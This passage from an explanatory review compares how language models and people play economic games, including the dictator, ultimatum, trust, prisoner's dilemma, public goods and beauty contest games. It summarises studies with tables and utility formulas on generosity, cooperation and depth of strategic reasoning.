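Seven of the ten models gave more than the human average of 28% when the prompt addressed them as players. As advisers, five recommended giving almost nothing. Llama 4 Scout gave nearly half of its own pot but told Player A to keep virtually everything. The human average comes from people dividing their own money, so it is a fair benchmark for the models' choices as players but a doubtful one for their advice.

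Some of the generosity seems to come from confusing the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for giving 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where the proposer loses everything if the other player refuses, but a dictator in this experiment would have gained from a refusal. Gemma 3 offered nothing for a similar reason. Its explanations cited rational self-interest, and it was relying on the other player to prefer something to nothing.

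### What an even split says about preferences

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes unequal outcomes. They used the full formula behind the aversions α and β, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

*U* = own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead).

Each dollar that a dictator gives changes *U* by 2β − 1 until the split is even, so dictators with a β below one half give nothing and those with a β above one half share equally. Each dollar past the even split changes *U* by −(1 + 2α), which is a loss for anyone who doesn't enjoy being behind. A model that always gives half must therefore have a β of at least one half, and a dislike of inequality, however strong, can't explain a gift of more than half.

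Cook and colleagues reported their estimates as logarithms, which convert to a β between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 gave zero every time, so the researchers could not estimate its parameters, but its β must be below one half. For people, they cite a meta-analysis with averages of 0.42 for one kind of aversion and 0.49 for the other. They use α and β the other way round from most economists and do not state whether they swapped the human figures to match. The human β could therefore be either number, but both are below one half, while β for the eight models is above it.

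The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Taken literally, a β of 1.5 means the player would rather burn a dollar than be a dollar further ahead, because burning it costs her $1 but spares her $1.50 of discomfort. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more for this reason. The experiments didn't let the models burn money, so the high values depend entirely on how the researchers modelled randomness in the answers.

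In their model, which counts the pot as 1, the probability of each gift is proportional to exp(*U*/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. Since *U* changes at the two rates just given, the distribution of gifts depends only on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, and these two quantities aren't enough to determine α, β and λ separately. For Phi 4, the published estimates are equivalent to β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. The values β = 0.71, α = 0 and λ = 0.07 predict almost the same gifts, but describe a player with a much milder dislike of being ahead and no objection to being behind. The data are enough to tell whether β is above or below one half, because that determines whether gifts cluster at the even split or at zero, but not to show that a model's aversion is three or seven times as strong as a person's.

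### Hiding the economic setting

Generosity fell sharply when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game. In one version, the dictator becomes a currency trader with the same payoffs. The trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer accepts a discount of *p*, the trader receives (1 − *p*) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price and receives the full $100,000.

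With this wording, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Across models, offers generally moved towards zero as the disguises made the other party more anonymous and the task less like dividing a pot. According to Cook and colleagues, the models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise works partly by making them draw less on training text about dictator and ultimatum games.

The result shows that a model's generosity depends on recognising a sharing problem, so the even split may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a job where nobody uses the word "divide". No people played the disguised version, so the result doesn't show that AI generosity is more fragile than human generosity. A human trader would be unlikely to give an institution a needless discount either, and experiments have found that people give less when the recipient is more distant.

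### Offers that the other player can refuse

The evidence for extra generosity is weaker in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) gave ten models the instructions of a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India. The stakes in that experiment ranged from 20 rupees, under two hours' local wages, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' wages. The 2026 study added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version, and asked each model for 150 answers in every condition.

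The table shows averages over the four original stakes. The villagers played only the ultimatum game.

| Player | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% |
| *People in the 2011 experiment* | 19% | – |
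| Kimi K1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 6% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |

Two of the model names are uncertain. Polachek and colleagues refer to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but their list of software identifiers has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Five models clearly offered more than the villagers on average, three offered less, and GPT-4 and Opus offered about the same. Only GPT-5.1 offered more than the usual human average of 40%. The villagers' average was just 19%, probably because the instructions in the 2011 experiment included the advice that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. The villagers are the better benchmark because the models received the same advice, so the high offers show that some models followed this advice less closely than the villagers did.

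Five of the ten models offered less in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, whereas people tend to offer more. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand how the recipient's power to reject an offer changes the game. The wording may also have contributed, since the argument for a minimal offer is much longer in the ultimatum instructions than in the dictator ones.

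Higher stakes reduced human offers from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, and they started at 6%. Opus offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000, so a study that used only one stake could have placed it well above or well below the human average.

The sharpest contradiction between studies involved Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Xie and colleagues had it propose how to split $100 in the ultimatum game, it often offered $90 to $99, which they interpreted as a sign of altruism. The same numbers would also appear if the model mistakenly reported the amount it meant to keep. In another study, a version of the same model offered 2% when given the Indian instructions.

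In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found offers of more than half the money from several other models. They tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
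|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes: a selfish one, which they name after the logical Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, a human-like one, and an altruistic one with offers well above half. A single model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person. Its average of 44% is similar to a human offer but far from both of these figures.

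"Altruistic" may be the wrong word for the highest offers. The models' explanations mainly cited the risk that the other player might refuse. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to be sure of getting something. This strategy makes sense only if the chance that the responder accepts an even split is below 20%, because only then is a certain $1 better than a chance of $5. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, no responder refuses an even split, because the lowest acceptable share, α/(1 + 2α), stays below one half however large α is. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason does not prove what produced an offer, but neither kindness nor sensible caution explains offers this high well.

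The selfish and altruistic extremes may also be specific to particular models. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment on five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro) and found neither extreme. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, a range that includes the human average. Gu suggests that training on human feedback has moved models towards human norms. The comparison with Araujo and Uhlig's study can't establish this, because the models they tested were not only older but mostly small enough to run on a notebook computer. Together with Bin Tareaf's twelve open models, whose offers averaged 42.5%, these results show no general tendency for AI proposers to offer more than people.

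### Accepting what people refuse

Human responders often turn down offers below about 20% of the total. Four of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment would have accepted less than that on average, and GPT-5 mini would have accepted almost any offer. Wang and colleagues compared models directly with human players and also found that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o was willing to take $1 out of $100 in all 100 of its runs.

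The exceptions are models that require an equal split. Llama 3.1 405B accepted no less than $50 out of $100 in the tests by Xie and colleagues, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B had high average thresholds in the experiment of Araujo and Uhlig. Gu found that all five chatbots set thresholds 11 to 26 percentage points higher when they acted for a person than when they acted for themselves. A model's willingness to accept a tiny share for itself may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would bargain for a client.

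### Trust

In the trust game, one player decides how much money to risk by sending it to another, who then decides how much to give back. In the data of Mei and colleagues, both OpenAI models sent more than people on average, but the distributions differed more than the averages did. GPT-4 generally sent half, while people tended towards the extremes, and a substantial fraction of them sent everything. The 2024 models also sent about half. Out of $100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent $53.20 on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro sent $51.20, and the other three mostly sent $50.

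Sending money is weak evidence of generosity because the sender can profit from it. If receivers return 37% of the tripled amount, as people typically do, the sender gets back $1.11 for each dollar sent. A selfish player who expected this and did not mind the risk would send everything, so sending half may reflect caution as much as trust.

Returning money is a cleaner test because the game ends there. When the sender had invested $50, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 of the $150 they then held. That is two thirds, far above the usual 37%. Xie and colleagues describe this as returning the investment and half of the profit. It leaves the sender with $150, including the $50 she never sent, and the receiver with $50. Returning $50 would have left each player with $100, so dislike of inequality cannot explain the models' choice.

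### Is it one trait?

Unselfishness could explain why a player would both give generously and accept little. Mei and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They assumed that a player gives her own payoff a weight of *b* and her partner's a weight of 1 − *b*, and looked for the value of *b* that best fits the choices. For the two OpenAI models it was about 0.5, so they acted as if both payoffs counted equally. Xie and colleagues found the same for the 2024 models as a group, while people's choices fitted a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff.

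Equal weights alone do not predict an even split. If the player simply adds up the two payoffs, every division of $100 is worth the same to her. The prediction requires diminishing returns, so that an extra dollar matters more to whoever has less. Both teams also used a formula of this kind, in which the player maximises

√(own payoff) + √(partner's payoff).

This player gives exactly half as a dictator. As a responder, she accepts $1 out of $100, because refusing would leave both players with nothing. GPT-4o made both choices. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can also describe these choices, but only if β, the weight on being ahead, is at least one half and α, the weight on being behind, is about 0.01 or less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but GPT-4o would have to mind being ahead more.

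GPT-4o's choices in the trust game do not fit this preference. A player who maximises the sum of square roots would send $75 out of $100 even if she expected nothing back, and more if she expected a return. GPT-4o mostly sent $50. As a receiver, she would return $50 to equalise the payoffs, but GPT-4o tended to return $100. Xie and colleagues also measured how much the best-fitting preferences change from game to game. When payoffs were simply added, the inconsistency score was 0.143 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.114 for people, although the human figure combines the choices of many players.

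Differences between models give a further reason for doubt. If models differed mainly in unselfishness, those that offer more should accept smaller shares. But among the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, those that offered more also tended to demand more (the correlation between the average offer and the smallest acceptable share was +0.89). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits better with models having different ideas of a fair share, or expecting others to demand what they would demand themselves.

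GPT-4o's choices look more like a separate convention for each familiar game than a single preference. It divides a gift equally, takes any offer above zero, invests half, and shares the profit. Such conventions could also explain why Llama 4 Scout stopped giving when the dictator was described as a currency trader, since no rule about sharing applies to an ordinary sale.

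## Do AI models cooperate more than people, and does it last?

Early studies suggested that AI models cooperate more than people. In *Playing Games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in single-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people in earlier experiments. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 cooperated more than a typical human player, but the newer Llama 3 cooperated less.

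Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen comparisons of this kind, including these two, and called the direction of the gap "strikingly consistent". Models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people. But these differences are not all in the same direction, because moving closer to game theory's predictions in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperating less.

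Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also doesn't guarantee working well with others in general. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 and other models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and badly in games that require coordination. In one coordination game, the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Taking turns would suit them both, but each has to anticipate the other's next move.

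### Twelve open models over ten rounds

The twelve-model results in earlier sections come from SILICA, a test that Bin Tareaf built in 2026 to check whether groups of AI agents behave like groups of people. With the standard wording and payoffs, two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and four copies play ten rounds of the public goods game.

The table shows the average results. R1-Distill-7B, the only reasoning model, completed too few public goods games to include.

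| Player | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: round 1 | Public goods: round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
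| Phi3-mini | 83% | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73% | – | – |

Of the twelve models that played the prisoner's dilemma, ten cooperated at rates above the human range and two at rates below it. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, compared with 23% for the same models' ultimatum offers. The ten also include models from six developers, so the evidence that models generally differ from people in one direction is stronger here than in bargaining. But the two models below the human range differed from people as much as the ten above it did. Qwen3-4B never cooperated, while Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same series, always did.

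In the public goods game, the models began much closer to human behaviour. First-round contributions passed the equivalence test in eight of the eleven models with enough data, but by round 10 none passed. Human contributions usually fall over the rounds, whereas seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed level and only Qwen3-32B declined. Ten of the eleven finished at least 33 percentage points above the human benchmark. A researcher who ran only one round would have concluded that most of these models contribute about as much as people do.

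Bin Tareaf simulated the human decline with a simple program that contributes according to what the others have contributed. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Another simple program, which repeats choices that have worked well, cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the range that every language model missed. But it did not reproduce the decline in the public goods game, so neither program fully models human play.

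In another version of the public goods game, players could spend points to punish each other after every round, and each point spent took three from the target. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

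These results are less bad for the models than they look, because punishment can raise contributions less when they are already high. Human groups without punishment end up contributing about 15%, while several of the models were already contributing almost everything. That could explain why the models' contributions did not rise, but not why they fell. The human benchmark for punishment also comes from a single experiment, by Fehr and Gächter in 2000.

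### Models that reason before they answer

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated much less than models that answer straight away. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared pairs of models from four developers. Each model played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game once per trial, for 100 trials. In the public goods game, four players each contributed everything or nothing, and the experimenter doubled the total and divided it equally among them.

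| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was small for Claude, where the researchers tested the same model with reasoning off and on. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that OpenAI trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between them.

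Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen. This comparison keeps the model the same, but the steps were not neutral, because GPT-4o wrote them and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a plan is likely to defect, whether or not thinking carefully about the game would lead it to do so.

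In a single prisoner's dilemma, 37% of people cooperate. Four of the eight AI results are well above that rate, at 95% or more, and the other four are below it, at 16% or less. In two of the four pairs, reasoning moved the cooperation rate from one extreme to the other.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a more elaborate public goods game, based on a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and a group without that option, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute.

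Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people, who averaged 18.3. The other three models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models gave less, from an average of 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding. None of the four models without built-in reasoning ever gave that little.

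With o3-mini, however, more reasoning went with more cooperation. As the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to medium to high, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The result for the high setting comes from a single run, as do the results for o1-preview, another reasoning model.

Eight of the nine results were below the human average, the opposite of the final-round pattern in SILICA. The two studies tested different models and compared them with different groups of people. In the 2006 experiment, most participants moved to the group that allowed punishment, where contributions came close to the maximum. A model that gives 14 of its 20 tokens therefore contributes more than is typical of people who cannot punish free-riders, but less than is typical of people who can.

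Models and people also enforced cooperation differently. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o never punished. The frequent punishment in SILICA may therefore depend on participants having no option to reward.

### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the most extensive test of newer models, measures cooperation in 25 models with ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. People usually average about 37% in a single prisoner's dilemma and 38% in public goods games, which is near the middle of the models' range.

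The comparison with people is only rough, because the models' averages depend on which opponents Affonso chose. The nine most capable models played against fixed programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move, and each model faced each program only once per game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after a defection. It always cooperated in the first round, so over ten rounds it would have cooperated about 14% of the time with opponents who always defect, and more than 90% of the time with opponents who always cooperate. GPT-5 Nano's average, by contrast, was low because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

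Reasoning had small and mixed effects in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%). Reasoning therefore does not always cause the collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado observed in some models.

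Newer models also differ in how they finish a game. An opponent can't retaliate after the last round, and Affonso puts human cooperation in that round at 10–20%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, the last round, where game theory predicts defection. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

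*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with probability *p*. When each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20. When nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, which is also 20 if *p* is one half. At a risk of 10%, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, 16 more than meeting the target.

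In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. The researchers tested five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All except Grok contributed roughly an equal share, 18 to 21 units, at every risk above zero. Grok usually contributed far more than its share, even when the pool was already safe.

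Every model except Luna paid even when the risk was zero and the payment could help nobody. A strong dislike of risk might explain paying 20 units to remove a 10% chance of losing everything, but not paying when there is no risk. In another version, where players were told that only their own cash mattered, Haiku and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid a full share at 10%. Only Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

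Models that were willing to pay also sometimes got poor results. Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this collect 108 units, 12 short of the target, and Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2% of games. At high risk, where paying is worthwhile, they did worse than people. Gemini's groups reached the target every time, even at risk levels where paying made them worse off.

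In these results, models differ from people more clearly in how extreme their behaviour is than in whether they cooperate more or less. Models that answer without reasoning tend to cooperate, especially in the older studies and in SILICA. But the exceptions often hardly cooperate at all, and models from the same developer can be at opposite extremes. Some newer models have average cooperation rates close to the human average, but an average of 40% can come from a player who almost always cooperates with some opponents and almost never with others.

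### Why the first round can match when the last does not

Many people are conditional cooperators: they contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. Suppose each player has 20 points, everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution, and everyone follows the rule

next contribution = *a* + *b* × (average contribution of the others in the last round).

Here *b* measures how strongly a player responds to the others, and *a* is what she would give if they gave nothing. For human conditional cooperators, *b* is typically between 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows three groups that all start at 10 points and have a *b* of 0.6.

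| Value of *a* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 points | 10 | 14 | 19.9 |

The first group ends up contributing 13% of its points, close to the human benchmark of 15%. The others resemble the models in SILICA that stayed level or rose. Groups can therefore make identical first-round contributions, and even respond identically to other players, yet end up with opposite outcomes. The outcome depends on whether players give slightly less or slightly more than those they are responding to, because the difference builds up over the rounds.

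A separate study also found a human-like response with no decline in contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings. When told the other players' average contribution, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 points more for each extra point in that average, depending on the temperature, which is close to the human range. But average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size, while people's contributions in the comparison experiment fell by 0.91 points per round.

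Teo concludes that the models have a rule for responding to others but do not update their expectations as the game goes on. The arithmetic above suggests they may instead respond to each round but give too much regardless of what the others do. The slope *b* alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The mix of players in a group may also affect whether cooperation lasts. When people give 50% on average in round 1, some give a lot and others give little or nothing. Many of the generous players cut back once they see others free-riding. Four copies of a model that always gives half have the same average, but no free-riders to react to. The equivalence test in SILICA compares only the averages, so it cannot distinguish between these groups.

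Experiments with mixed groups support this explanation. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game without telling the players how long it would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate. In groups that included o1, GPT-4o's cooperation fell over the rounds, and it fell further when there were more o1 players. In groups with two of each model, overall cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%, even though o1 gradually cooperated more.

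Cooperation also declined outside that pairing. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three models in a public goods game started at roughly 40–60% and fell over ten rounds. It fell faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English. Steady or rising contributions were common among the small and medium-sized open models tested in SILICA and in Teo's experiments, but language models do not always behave this way.

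A change in the situation that strongly affects how much people cooperate can also have no effect on a model, or the opposite effect. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 28.5% when their partners changed, since they had less chance to build trust. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi Mini cooperated more when told that its partner would change, in 50% of rounds compared with 28% with a fixed partner. Each model figure comes from a single 100-round game, so the percentages could easily change in a repeat.

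## Do AI models play closer to game theory than people do?

Models play closer to game theory than people do in guessing contests and some asset markets, where a player can work out the solution from the instructions. In other competitive games, models have played further from game theory than people, or reasoned fewer steps ahead. Results in these games depend mainly on what players can calculate and what they expect of each other, and little on generosity.

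### Guessing what others will guess

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared buying shares to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

A player who thinks the others will guess at random expects an average of 50 and should guess 33. If she expects the others to work this out too, she should guess 22, and if she expects them to take that step as well, 15. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a player at any higher level chooses the best reply to players one level below. In this game, the guess at level *k* is

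50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which approaches 0 as *k* grows. Zero is also the game-theoretic prediction, because if everyone chooses it, no player can gain by switching to another number.

People usually stop reasoning early, and their most common guesses are at levels 1 and 2, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025). In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, students guessed 36.7 on average and nobody chose 0, the game-theoretic answer. Choosing 0 would have been a poor choice anyway, because the best guess for an eighteenth player facing 17 such students is about 24.

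In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated classic beauty contests with five models from 2024 and 2025. They described the opponents to each model, told it that it had the same knowledge and intelligence as those opponents, and collected 50 guesses per version of the contest. The table shows the average guesses for the six versions with published human averages.

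| Version | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, 18 students | 27.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two thirds, 18 students | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two thirds, 18 first-year students | 29.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Two thirds, 18 game theory conference-goers | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
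| Two thirds, 2 first-year students | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Two thirds, 2 conference-goers | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The models guessed lower than people in 28 of the 30 comparisons, the exceptions being GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when they played against game theory conference attendees. Against Nagel's students, the two GPT models each guessed about 22 on average, close to the ideal 24. Llama 4 Maverick's average guess of 2.8 was the closest to the game theory prediction but the furthest from the winning number.

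A player can guess low because it expects its opponents to reason well, as well as because it reasons through many steps itself. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people guess lower when their opponents are language models. All five models guessed lower against conference-goers than against first-year students. But in that comparison the researchers also changed the description of the model itself, so either change could explain the lower guesses.

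### The solution that models and people both miss

The contest is much simpler to solve with only two players, because the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are *a* and *b*, the target is two thirds of their average, or (*a* + *b*)/3, which is below the midpoint between them and so closer to the lower guess. A player who guesses zero therefore never loses, and she doesn't need to predict her opponent's guess. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. Zero can lose with three players. If they guess 0, 20 and 40, the target is 13.3 and the player who guessed 20 wins.

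Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the 500 model answers in the two-player versions, and it found none that explained this. The number of players also seemed to have little effect on the models' guesses. Against first-year students, each model's average guess changed by less than 3 points when the number of players fell from 18 to 2. In one typical answer, GPT-4o mini started from an average of 50, moved to 33 and settled on 22, as if there were many players.

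People do badly here too. In the original two-player experiment, 10% of students and 37% of conference-goers chose 0. The figure for the models comes from a stricter test, because it counts explanations rather than choices. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against conference-goers, so it usually chose 0 or a number very close to it. In its explanations, it tended to reach 0 by repeating the two-thirds step endlessly, which depends on the opponent reasoning the same way.

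### Does each model have a fixed level?

Smaller models do not tend to guess low. When Alekseenko and colleagues ran Nagel's two-thirds game on five sizes of Llama model, the average guess ranged from 53.0 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 17.7 for the largest, with 405 billion. Three of the five guessed higher than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also placed its model agents between levels 0 and 1, below human players. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that reasoning models did far better than other models and could outperform people.

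Teo, who tested Qwen2.5 models in a beauty contest and a public goods game, proposes that each model plays at a fixed level set by its size, and that it retrieves a way of playing that goes with the type of game instead of working one out from the rules. The best evidence comes from changes to the ending of the public goods game. The models cooperated more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end, so the general type of game affected how they played. But when the instructions identified the final round, the models did not cut their contributions, although a player reasoning backwards from the end would have.

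A fixed level of reasoning would also explain why raising a model's temperature is a poor way to reproduce the variety in people's answers. A group of people includes players who reason at different levels, while a higher temperature only spreads the model's answers more widely around its usual choice.

The evidence that the level stays fixed is weaker for the beauty contest, because Teo's models played it only once. In repeated contests, people's guesses fall towards 0 as they learn the results of earlier rounds, and *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found a similar fall among its model agents. Model size also had no clear effect on how much Teo's models contributed in the first round of the public goods game.

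### Undercutting by one shekel

The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, shows how many steps of reasoning a player takes. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, which is the level-0 choice. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39 in total. The best reply to 19 is 18, the best reply to 18 is 17, and the pattern continues down to 11. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the cycle starts again. Unlike in the beauty contest, the best replies never converge. As *General Social Agents* (2025) notes, the game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same request.

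Game theory instead predicts a particular mixture of requests. Asking for 20 always brings in exactly 20, so every other request in the mixture must also be worth 20 on average. For a request of *x*, this means

*x* + 20 × (probability that the other player asks for *x* + 1) = 20.

Setting *x* to 19 gives a 5% probability of requesting 20. Lowering *x* one step at a time gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% falls on 15, and players never ask for less. A player who follows game theory therefore asks for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time.

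In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the game to eight models in early 2024, with 1,000 sessions each. Among the 108 people in the original experiment, the most common request was 17, or level 3. The more advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 19 or 20. This put them about two levels below the typical person and further than people were from the game-theoretic mixture, the opposite of the beauty contest result. GPT-3.5's requests were instead spread over all levels, more widely than people's. No model's distribution matched the human one.

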